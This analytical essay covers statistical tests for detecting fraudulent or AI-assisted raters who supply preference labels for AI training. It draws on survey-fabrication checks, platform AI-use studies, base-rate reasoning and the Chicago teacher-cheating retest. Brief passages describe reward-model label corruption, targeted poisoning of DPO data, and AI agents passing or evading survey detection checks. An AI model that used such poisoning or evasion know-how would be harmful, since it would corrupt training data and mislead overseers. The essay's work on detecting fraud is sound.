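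For each respondent, the test finds the other person in the survey whose answers match most closely. If the two match on more than 85% of questions, the respondent counts as a high match. Kuriakose and Robbins considered fabrication likely when high matches made up more than 5% of a survey.

The researchers based the 85% cut-off on simulations of 1,000 people answering 100 yes-or-no questions, apparently with each answer equally likely. Across 100,000 simulated surveys, a respondent's closest match shared 66% of their answers on average, and none shared more than 85%. Two respected US survey series also had almost no high matches. When the researchers applied the test to 1,008 national surveys from 154 countries (Good Authority, *Can you trust international surveys?*, 2016), it flagged nearly one in five.

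The Pew Research Center, which conducts international surveys itself, investigated the test in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016). The researchers reran the simulation but let opinion be lopsided on some questions, as in real life. They also tried the test on real surveys that they had little reason to suspect. The simulations and the subsamples of US election survey data in this table had 1,000 respondents each.

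| Data | High matches |
|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 evenly split questions | 0% |
| Simulation, 60 questions with varied splits | 15% (median) |
| Simulation, 20 questions with varied splits | 91% (median) |
| US election survey, 80 questions with 2–4 options | 25% (median) |
| US election survey, 20 questions with 2–4 options | 87% (median) |
| Four Pew political polls | 12–39% |
| Mormons in a Pew religion survey | 39% |
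| Jews in the same religion survey | 1% |

Supervisors had monitored the Pew poll interviews live, so widespread copying was very unlikely. The Mormons gave similar answers because they had similar beliefs. In *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion*, Pew's president, Dimock (2016), rejected the one-in-five claim and warned that deleting flagged interviews could remove real agreement.

Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that a flag was not proof of fraud and that the 85% cut-off was "not a magic number". He and Kuriakose had never meant the test for every kind of survey. He added that the test had found a small group of fabricated interviews at the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, and had led another project to discover that it had published the wrong data file.

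Pew's criticism of the null model is convincing, because a simulation of evenly divided opinion is a poor guide to places where people agree. But the criticism doesn't show that the flagged international surveys were honest, and Robbins's examples suggest the test can be useful if someone investigates each flag. The one-in-five figure was a count of flags, and the researchers had no way to turn it into an estimate of fraud.

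Preference labels can be even less suitable for the test than a short survey. Suppose 101 honest raters each judge the same 20 comparisons, and any two have a 70% chance of agreeing on each one. A given pair has about a 3.5% chance of agreeing on at least 18. Each rater has 100 possible partners, so, treating the pairs as independent, a rater has about a 97% chance of matching at least one other rater that closely, and almost everyone would look like a copier.

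Comparing raters works much better when they share more items. With 350 shared items, as in the smaller version of DICES, the chance of a high match between any two of these raters is less than one in a billion, so a match that close would need explaining. One person could be using two accounts, or two people could be copying the same chatbot, but two honest raters with nearly identical views could also match this closely.

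### What labels offer that ballots don't

A labelling company knows which account submitted each label, decides who sees which item and can ask the same question again. It can therefore test for cheating without a complete theory of how honest raters behave.

If the company knows who made each label, it can compare raters with their own past work. This avoids some false alarms, since a person's unusual tastes will usually show up in their earlier labels too. The comparison is less useful for new raters and for anyone who cheated from the beginning.

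Random assignment removes another source of error. One of the tests that Klimek and colleagues used on Turkish election data assumes that how a village assigns voters to polling stations is unrelated to how they vote. A labelling platform can make the equivalent assumption true by assigning items to raters at random. Suppose each rater receives 200 random items from a pool in which raters call 30% harmful on average. Chance differences between batches would typically move a rater's percentage by about three points, so they would not plausibly explain a rater who calls only 12% harmful. That rater may be lenient, careless or copying a lenient chatbot, and the company still has to find out which.

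A company could also record raters' screens during randomly chosen sessions, with their knowledge, much as researchers sent observers to random polling stations in Moscow. If raters agreed with a chatbot much less often in those sessions, that would be good evidence that some of them normally copied it. The company could use the difference to estimate how much copying takes place without identifying anyone, though being watched might also make honest raters work differently.

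Repeated items can expose random clicking, though not consistent copying from a chatbot. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate the chance that a rater gives the same label twice as

0.5 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

where η is the share of items that the rater judges carefully and δ measures how changeable a careful person's judgements are. A coin-flipper repeats a label 50% of the time. If a careful rater does so 93% of the time, about ten repeats are enough to tell the two apart with an error rate of around 5% each way. At the 68% rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, the company would need about 80 repeats.

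Companies can also plant items with known answers, or have an expert check a rater's work on items that have none. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four datasets they studied, even an ideal checker would need to inspect roughly 100–500 labels per rater to judge how careful that rater was. They note that a company with enough experts to do this could hire them to label the data instead.

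Planted items might catch raters who copy a popular chatbot if careful people agree on the answer and the chatbot gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues' conditioned agreement score similarly relies on agreement between people that the AI's answer doesn't explain. Suitable items may be hard to find, because Nakamura and colleagues found that AI models disagree with one another mostly on texts that also divide people. Raters who recognised the planted items could also tell other raters about them.

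Planting actual cheating would be the most valuable. A company could pay one group to label honestly under supervision and another to cheat in specified ways, including copying from current chatbots on only some items. It could then mix their work with everyone else's and see which raters each test flagged. Unlike an election analyst, the company would know which of these people had cheated, so it could measure each test's false alarm rate and sensitivity. However, the supervised group might label more carefully than they would alone at home, which would make the false alarm rate look too low.

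## How common rater fraud is, and how often a flag would be right

Even if a labelling company has measured a test's sensitivity and false alarm rate, the test's precision also depends on prevalence, meaning the share of all raters who cheat. Suppose a company runs a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate on 10,000 raters:

| Raters who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest raters flagged | Precision |
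|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 80% | 6,400 | 100 | 98% |

The last column comes from the formula

Precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f is the false alarm rate and p is the prevalence. The test is equally good in every row. Most flags are wrong in the first row because honest raters outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so even 5% of them is a much longer list than all the cheats together.

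At its stricter setting, Chatbot Arena's test for anomalous users had a precision of 93%, but half the users in that trial were anomalous. If only 1% had been, the precision would have been 12%.

If 1% of raters cheat and a test catches 80% of them, nine in ten flags will be right only if the test falsely flags no more than about 0.09% of honest raters, or one in 1,100. To demonstrate a rate that low, a company would have to run the test on more than 3,000 honest raters without a false alarm. Prolific's trial of its authenticity check included only 124 surveys completed by people.

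### The early estimates

The best-known estimate of AI use among crowdworkers dates from June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones from an earlier study, then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries. It attributed 21 (46%) to AI at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%.

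The published range of 33–46% therefore reflects two choices of cut-off. It leaves out the uncertainty from the small sample, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%. The researchers chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for AI. Keystroke records give some support for the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier attributed none of those five to AI.

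A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), gave a similar task to 161 workers on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of them used AI. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image. That experiment also gives a reason to distrust self-reports, because only 11 of the 31 people whom strict rules identified as AI users admitted it.

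A third figure, 45%, is less reliable. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions" in the researchers' own work. The similarly titled paper on copying and pasting, apparently a later version, gives 45% as the share of people who copied or pasted something on one page of a pilot study. If both describe the same data, the earlier version overstated what the researchers had observed.

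### The dispute over survey platforms

In early 2026, Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued in a *PNAS* letter that AI contamination of surveys was "real and substantial". Westwood's AI agent had earlier passed nearly every attention check. The two had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. They also projected that AI help in 4.4% of responses would inflate a survey result by 2.3 percentage points.

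Rothschild and colleagues published a reply themselves after *PNAS* rejected it in May 2026. They argue that Westwood's work mixes up three things: a person asking a chatbot for help, an agent completing a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that finds and completes surveys on a platform without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated only the second. They also argue that Westwood and Frederick probably overestimated AI use, because the two gave no sign of having applied the usual safeguards. They add that nobody can check the estimate without the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis.

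The complaint about missing details is fair, though Westwood has made a similar one about Prolific's authenticity check. The complaint about safeguards is weaker. Safeguards affect how much AI use a careful researcher would see, but an estimate of how often people use AI when nothing stops them has to exclude safeguards. The reply's distinction between the three kinds of AI use is its most useful part for anyone studying labels. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better belongs to the first kind, and a count of autonomous agents would leave that rater out.

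*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study, ran the authenticity check on 5,200 people recruited through ten platforms. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most about 1% on every other platform. Prolific funded the study. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and David Rothschild, a former adviser to the company, were also among its seven researchers.

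Even the Mechanical Turk flags may have had little to do with chatbots. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, while three chatbots that the team ran on the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures. He suspects that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged responses. The study also found signs that people were using AI to improve their answers, particularly to open or difficult questions. But differences in the quality of human work between platforms were several times as large as the effects of agents or AI help.

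These financial ties are a reason for caution, but Gordon and Rothschild also co-wrote the 2025 follow-up that found a third of Prolific workers using AI, a result that was awkward for the company. The new results also limit how many honest people the check could have flagged by mistake. If it flagged no more than about 1% of everyone on a platform, it can't have flagged many more than 1% of the honest people there. The results don't limit how many agents it could have missed.

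### Seven platforms and a human baseline

An independent team, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, gave the same survey to people in person and on seven platforms, so they had a better way to interpret their flags. They flagged anyone who failed at least one of their five best AI-detection tests.

| Where people took the survey | People | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
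| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The last column isn't the share of AI agents, because some honest people fail and some agents may pass. A standard correction allows for both:

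Prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If we use the in-person false alarm rate and assume the tests catch every case, as they did with commercial agents working alone, the formula gives a prevalence of 3.7% on Prolific and about 40% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught only 67% of cases, as they did with the product that best evaded them with a person's help, the estimates would rise to about 6% and 60%.

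The correction assumes that honest people fail equally often at home and in front of a research assistant. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues point out that people at home might look up answers or paste text. If 6% of honest people on Prolific fail for such reasons, the estimate for Prolific falls to zero. Prolific's failure rate also wasn't significantly higher than the in-person rate. Such reasons probably don't explain all the failures on Mechanical Turk, where 37% failed a typing test that nobody failed in person.

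More than 16% of the people in the in-person group failed certain tests that the researchers had considered using. Without this human baseline, the researchers could have mistaken such failures for signs of many AI agents.

### The survey that was supposedly 97% bots

Two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, drew that kind of conclusion in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They reported that only 14 of the 529 participants in a Mechanical Turk study (2.6%) were valid human respondents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* explains that Webb and Tangney analysed raw responses without basic quality checks, included people who hadn't finished the questionnaire, and treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots. The survey was also long, dull and poorly paid, which gave real people reason to lose focus.

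Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, called the central claims "radically misleading" and noted that others had repeated them widely. A second response, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, also blamed the study's design for much of the poor data.

*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) covers four studies over five years of who was producing bad answers on such platforms. The researchers asked people with a history of poor responses to name everyday objects in pictures, and 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The participants' answers also showed human habits. Those who saw an arbitrary low number before estimating the height of Mount Everest guessed lower, which a script that clicks at random wouldn't do. The researchers also invited suspicious participants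 to video interviews and met real people, many with limited English.

The video interviews are strong evidence, even though one of the researchers, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which recruits survey participants and screens out bad ones. The studies ended in 2023, so they can't show how many people with limited English now use a chatbot to write their answers.

The suspicious answers were often useless, but not for the suspected reason. A labelling company could make the same mistake with a rented account. The account's labels might look random because the person using it struggles to read the answers they are rating, in which case a search for scripts or chatbots would find nothing.

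Very high reported fraud rates are sometimes correct. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by the US research organisation NORC, mentions a project that received 981 responses within four hours, only three of them authentic. But a survey answered by strangers is very different from a labelling project with registered contractors, so its fraud rate is a poor guide to the rate among contractors.

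### Matching ChatGPT histories to submissions

All of these estimates infer AI use from traces in the answers, the typing or the browser. In October 2026 Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, took a more direct route. In an earlier study, several hundred Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The researchers now asked the same people for their Prolific records, and 408 supplied usable ones. They covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The comparison worked as follows:

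1. Take each submission that lasted no more than two hours and fell within the period that the worker's ChatGPT history covers.
2. Check whether the worker sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing it. They had done so in 12,564 submissions.
3. Have an AI model read those messages and the replies, and judge whether ChatGPT supplied or materially added to an answer.
4. Count the submission as assisted if ChatGPT did so at least once.

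The result was 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7–1.3%. The lead author checked a random 100 of the submissions from the second step and agreed with the model on 88. The rate did not detectably rise over more than three years, though chatbots improved enormously in that time.

The top 5% of workers (21 people) accounted for 64% of ChatGPT-assisted submissions, about 217 each, while the other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven. Most assisted submissions were not copied wholesale, and 40% contained a single exchange with ChatGPT.

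About 53% of assisted submissions involved bounded responses, such as choices and ratings. This is the best evidence so far that people use chatbots to choose answers as well as to write them. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions. About 55% of assisted submissions involved subjective or personal answers, a category that includes preferences and evaluations of other material.

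Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the unassisted ones. In 60 cases the worker's messages to ChatGPT contained instructions that prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. Some of the researchers may never have looked for AI, so these figures don't measure how well they could have detected it, but they do show that payment records can't be used to identify honest work.

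The 1% could be too high, because it counts help that a study may have allowed and comes from regular ChatGPT users, who probably get more help than other workers. It could also be too low, because 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues had no histories from those services. People who cheat constantly may also be less willing to share their records, although those who shared their Prolific histories used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't.

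A separate part of the study suggests that direct questions can undercount AI use. The researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and asked about 500 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 11% said yes. The rest saw short lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Only some lists included the statement about AI, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate of how many workers had used it, without identifying them. This method gave 14%.

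Yet 68% of the 408 workers had received help from ChatGPT at least once. About 63% of surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if the 408 were typical of them, at least 43% of all workers should have had help at some point. But the 408 may not be typical. They had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many chances to lapse once, and people may forget one question they asked a chatbot two years ago. In another Prolific survey, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of roughly 800 participants admitted to using AI for open-ended answers. The researchers had promised participants that admitting it wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies.

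The gap between 68% and 1% also makes it unclear whom to count as a cheat. Only 13.5% of the 408 workers had help on at least 2% of their submissions, and no statistical test of labels is likely to find someone who asks a chatbot once in a thousand tasks. If a company cares only about heavy users, and they make up 5% of raters as the 21 workers did here, 46% of the flags from the test in the first table would be correct. If the company flags single submissions instead, the table's 1% row is a closer guide.

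### Would AI-training contractors be different?

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for contractors who label data for AI companies, but features of their work suggest that they might use AI more than Prolific workers do. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in longer and better-paid tasks, and they excluded tasks over two hours. Contractors may also do the same kind of comparison all day, so they gain more from finding a chatbot prompt they can reuse hundreds of times than Prolific workers who move between unrelated surveys do.

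The kind of task probably has a large effect too. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) says the risk is highest in tasks with a lot of text and lower in settings with supervision or identity checks. This helps to explain how AI use could be as high as a third in a summarising task but only 1% across all kinds of surveys. But a job like OpenAI's Project Lily falls into both groups, because it involves a lot of reading and writing and reviewers supervise the work.

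Other differences point towards less cheating. Contractors can lose a steady income, as those who spoke to Cox did, while the Prolific workers who broke a ban on AI were still paid. Companies that hire experts may attract people who take some pride in the work. It's hard to guess which effects are stronger, and the gap that Xu and Malkin found between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is a reason not to rely on a figure from elsewhere.

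A company could use the correction formula to estimate what share of its raters cheat, but if cheating is rare, the estimate will be very sensitive to the test's false alarm rate. Suppose a test with 80% sensitivity flags 8% of raters. If its false alarm rate is 5%, about 4% of raters cheat and 40% of the flags are right. If the false alarm rate is 7%, only about 1.4% cheat and 14% of the flags are right. The company would need to test a couple of thousand honest raters to tell 5% from 7% reliably.

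### Running several tests

Each additional test increases the chance that an honest rater is flagged at least once. An investigator who distrusts any single test might check last digits, runs of identical labels, agreement with a chatbot, agreement with colleagues and sudden changes over time. If ten such tests each have a 5% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, about 40% of honest raters (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will receive at least one flag.

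In the example with 10,000 raters, if 5% cheat and the ten tests together catch all of them, the tests flag 500 cheats and about 3,800 honest raters. Only 12% of the flagged raters are then cheats. Repeating a single test also adds false flags. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week, would flag 93% of honest raters at least once in a year if its errors were independent from week to week.

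The usual remedy is a stricter cut-off. If each of the ten tests flags only 0.5% of honest raters, about 5% of honest raters will be flagged at least once. But a stricter cut-off also catches fewer fraudulent raters, especially those who copy only some of their labels.

Another option is to act only on raters who fail two particular tests. With 80% sensitivity, a 5% false alarm rate and 5% of raters cheating, one flag is right 46% of the time, and flags from two independent tests are right 93% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, however. An honest rater with conventional tastes may agree unusually often with two chatbots for the same reason, so the second flag would look like confirmation when it only repeats the first mistake.

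Zhang, Walatka and colleagues ran all their tests on the same people in person, so they could count how many failed at least one without assuming the tests were independent. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs across many of a worker's submissions, which makes sense when so few workers account for most of the AI use. A company that does this would need the same kind of count from honest raters who have done a similar amount of work, because a rater with 1,000 submissions has far more opportunities to look suspicious by chance than one with ten.

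## What missed fraud and false accusations cost, and what a flag should lead to

When few raters cheat, even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Whether a company should act on a flag depends on how the harm of keeping a cheat compares with the harm of punishing an honest person. If it considers a wrongful dismissal nine times as bad as keeping a cheat, it should dismiss someone only when it is more than 90% sure that person cheated. At 90%, the expected harms of keeping and dismissing them are equal (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9).

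### How much damage bad labels do

*Aligning to Illusions* provides some of the best evidence on the harm from missed fraud. Wenbin Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in clean test pairs. The margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

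A developer who checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley-Terry-Luce model helps to explain why the margin falls so much faster than accuracy. If raters prefer A with probability P and someone swaps a random share s of the labels, the data show a preference for A with probability

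s + (1 − 2s) × P

A 2-point lead for A corresponds to a P of 88%. Swapping 20% of labels lowers the observed rate to 73%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1 point. A stays ahead as long as s is below 50%.

With limited data, some pairs do change order. At 10% corruption, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart, though some of these changes were improvements, which partly offset the new errors. Wu also had corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a clean reward model to grade their choices. At 50% corruption, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers available, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chosen answers were getting better.

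These results are fairly reassuring about ordinary carelessness. About half of a random clicker's labels still match their real preferences, so random clickers would have to supply about a third of all labels to corrupt a sixth of them. The average rater in the Helpful-Harmless data supplied less than 1% of the comparisons. Missing one careless rater would do little harm in a project of that size, but it could do more in a specialist project with ten raters, where one person may supply a tenth of the data.

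Non-random errors can do much more damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the widest margins, the reward signal stayed largely intact, but swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins almost eliminated it. Raters are probably most tempted to guess or consult a chatbot on these close calls. Deliberate sabotage is even more dangerous. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that carefully chosen corruption can match the effect of random corruption while altering far less data.

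Wu didn't test labels copied from an AI. The errors in such labels all lean towards one chatbot's preferences, so collecting more of the labels would not average the errors out. Wu's models were also smaller than most commercial reward models, and the commercial models may tolerate more random noise.

Raters can't be relied on to notice if someone changes their labels. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of answers. Right after four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

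The page showed only one answer, without its A or B label, so the swap was easy to miss. In 69 cases, people who raised no objection gave reasons that fitted the answer they had actually chosen, which suggests they remembered something of it. But in 42 cases, they praised features of the answer they had rejected.

### Suspended without an explanation

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, reports that about 31% of the data workers surveyed had been suspended, and that 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. Only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with grievances may be overrepresented. Not every suspension involved suspected cheating.

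One former Outlier worker logged in to find that the platform had suspended their account for violating community guidelines. They emailed support and received what looked like a standard reply. Three months later, a manager they had worked with got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them and that nobody had reviewed the case until the manager intervened. That is plausible, though Outlier hasn't confirmed it.

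Another Outlier worker, in India, spent about three days comparing pairs of model answers and earned roughly $20–30, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Outlier then suspended the worker's account, saying in an email that they had breached its policy, and paid them nothing. The company wouldn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

About 30 people on Mechanical Turk told a workers' group that they had suddenly lost access to their accounts, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*. Some couldn't withdraw money they had already earned.

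An accusation can also spread beyond the people who need to know. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets, one titled "Good and Bad Folks", that listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating".

None of these accounts proves that a company punished an innocent person for cheating, and Cox doesn't show that any of the dismissals at OpenAI's contractors were wrongful. But the rules for that work could lead to mistakes. They ban Grammarly, a writing assistant, as well as ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). A rater who judged two answers honestly and then corrected the grammar of their explanation could break the same rules as one who copied a verdict. Since reviewers must not reveal their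 suspicions, the rater may never get to explain.

Krista Pawloski, one of the Mechanical Turk workers who lost access, told the union's researchers that platforms justify saying so little as a way to stop scammers. She objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people".

### Who looks like an outlier

There appear to be no published figures on which groups of raters quality systems flag most often, and the survey of data workers doesn't break suspensions down by group. Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that some groups would be wrongly flagged more often than others. The near-duplicate test for faked interviews flagged many Mormons because their beliefs were similar, and many of the supposed bots on survey platforms turned out to be people with limited English.

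Disabled raters may also be at risk of false accusation. About a third of the workers in the union's survey reported a disability. A test for pasted text could flag someone who dictates their answers, because they press very few keys.

Tests that compare raters with one another put minority raters at particular risk of false accusation. Suppose nine in ten raters on a safety project belong to a majority group. On 80% of comments, any two raters agree 80% of the time. The other 20% contain a phrase that majority raters call harmful 20% of the time and minority raters 80% of the time. A majority rater will agree with a randomly chosen colleague on about 77% of all comments, and a minority rater on about 71%.

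If the company judges each rater on 200 comments and removes everyone below 74%, it will lose about 15% of the majority and 79% of the minority. The share of raters who call the disputed phrase harmful will fall from 26% to about 22%. A developer that blocks text when a quarter of raters object would then allow the phrase, even though nobody had cheated or changed their mind. In real data, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of harm labels.

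The company could avoid much of this by checking which comments a flagged rater disagrees on. The minority raters in this example agree with everyone else as often as usual on ordinary comments, while a random clicker would disagree more often on those too.

Some annotators' labels differ from their colleagues' because they know more. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker could appeal, but said that managers often told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead of appealing.

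### How to check a flagged rater

When a rater is flagged, a company can set their recent labels aside, keep paying them and collect new evidence before deciding whether to dismiss them. Wu's results suggest that a short delay would do little harm in a large project. The new evidence should come from something other than the pattern that raised the flag.

Repeating items is a cheap first check on a flagged rater. For example, the company could give the rater 30 A/B comparisons they have already judged, and clear the rater if at least 20 of the new labels match the old ones. An honest rater who is 80% consistent would pass about 97% of the time, and a random clicker about 5%.

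In the earlier example with 10,000 raters, of whom 5% cheated, the test flagged 400 cheats and 475 honest raters. If the cheats were all random clickers and the honest raters were 80% consistent, about 380 cheats and 12 honest raters would fail the repeat, so 97% of those who failed would be cheats. The rule is much less fair if the task is hard. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were 68% consistent, and at that rate about 35% of honest raters would fail.

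A rater who copies an AI and is asked to label the same items again will nearly always pass by asking the same chatbot, unless the repeat is supervised, for example over a shared screen with no chatbot available. Suppose a rater's original labels matched the chatbot's 95% of the time, but their own judgement agrees with it only 65% of the time. Under supervision, their new labels will match their original ones on about 64% of items.

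That is still close to the pass mark, so more than four in ten copiers would pass with only 30 items. With 100 items and a pass mark of 72, about 98% of honest raters would pass and about 5% of copiers. The company can also compare how often the rater agrees with the chatbot in the two sessions. A drop from 95% to 65% suggests copying, whereas someone who honestly shares the chatbot's tastes should agree with it about as often as before. The company can plant items with known answers in the same session.

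An interview is better for finding innocent explanations than for exposing a liar. It may show that the rater misunderstood the instructions, uses dictation software or shares an internet connection with a colleague. Asking a rater to defend particular labels is less useful. Wu's participants often gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, so a cheat can invent a good reason for a copied label, and an honest rater may explain a real choice poorly.

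Because supervision can change how people work, the company should also put some unflagged raters through the same session and compare the two groups.

### Catching cheating teachers in Chicago

The Chicago school system ran a check of this kind in 2002. Some teachers were raising their pupils' scores on multiple-choice tests by changing answers or giving them away. As with labels, investigators had a large table of fixed-choice answers and no record of how anyone had produced them. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt developed a way to use two indicators to find suspicious classrooms.

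One indicator is an unusual rise and fall in scores. Gains from cheating shouldn't last, because the pupils haven't learned anything. Each classroom therefore receives the score

g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

where g₁ is the classroom's rank for improvement this year, from 0 to 1, and g₂ is the same pupils' rank for improvement the next year. A class that goes from the 95th percentile to the 10th scores 1.71, while a class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5.

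The other indicator is a suspicious pattern of answers. It combines four measures:

- how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers is, given the pupils' past scores and backgrounds
- how similar the pupils' answers are across the whole test
- whether that similarity is concentrated in a few questions
- whether pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Jacob and Levitt estimated how common cheating was without a complete theory of how honest classes answer. They used two indicators, suspicious answers and sharp rises and falls in scores, which were almost unrelated across most classrooms. Among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, sharp rises and falls were much more common. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that it took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. Their estimate assumes that, without cheating,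 the weak relationship among ordinary classrooms would also have held among those with the most suspicious answers.

They also altered answers in real data to see what the method would catch. When they corrected six answers for half a class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases. When they simulated a good teacher who produced the same gain honestly, it wrongly flagged about 2% of cases.

The head of Chicago's schools invited Jacob and Levitt to test the method, as they report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). They had to choose classrooms before the next year's scores existed, so they relied on the current year's gains and answer patterns. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of it and kept the answer sheets under close guard. The table shows how average scores changed between the two tests. A typical pupil gains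 about 15 points in a year.

| Classrooms | Number | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | −6.8 | – |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 17 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 24 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

The last two groups make the result convincing. The randomly chosen classes lost very little, which suggests that scores didn't fall elsewhere just because staff had told pupils that the retest didn't count. The classes with unusually large gains but normal answer patterns kept nearly all of those gains, and in reading none of them lost more than seven points, while over 80% of the most suspicious classes did. This suggests that the suspicious classes weren't just falling back towards the average after an unusually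 good year.

Even then, the school system didn't treat a failed retest as proof of who had cheated. It investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest drops in scores, examining erasures on the answer sheets and visiting schools. It eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

The retest also showed that the best predictor of a fall in scores was a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers look far more incriminating, but they predicted falls only weakly. A labelling company that compared long runs of the same label with the results of supervised relabelling might also find only a weak link.

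The design of the retest transfers to preference labels, but the indicators don't transfer well because these labels have no correct answers and no scores to inflate. A company could ask three groups of raters to relabel items under supervision: raters a test flagged, raters with unusual records that the test didn't flag, and raters chosen at random. The people running the sessions shouldn't know which group each rater is in.

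### The comparison with paper ballots

Post-election audits also collect evidence independent of the suspicious pattern. Officials draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and compare them with the reported results. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep drawing ballots until the sample strongly supports the reported winner or they have counted every ballot. High turnout or odd digits don't affect the conclusion, which is why Pennsylvania's audits were better evidence about the 2024 count than Mebane's model.

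An audit of this kind can only check whether officials counted the ballots correctly. In Vlasikha, where someone probably replaced ballots overnight, an accurate recount would have confirmed the false result. A labelling company would have the same problem if it checked its database against its log of clicks, because the log would also contain the clicks that entered copied labels.

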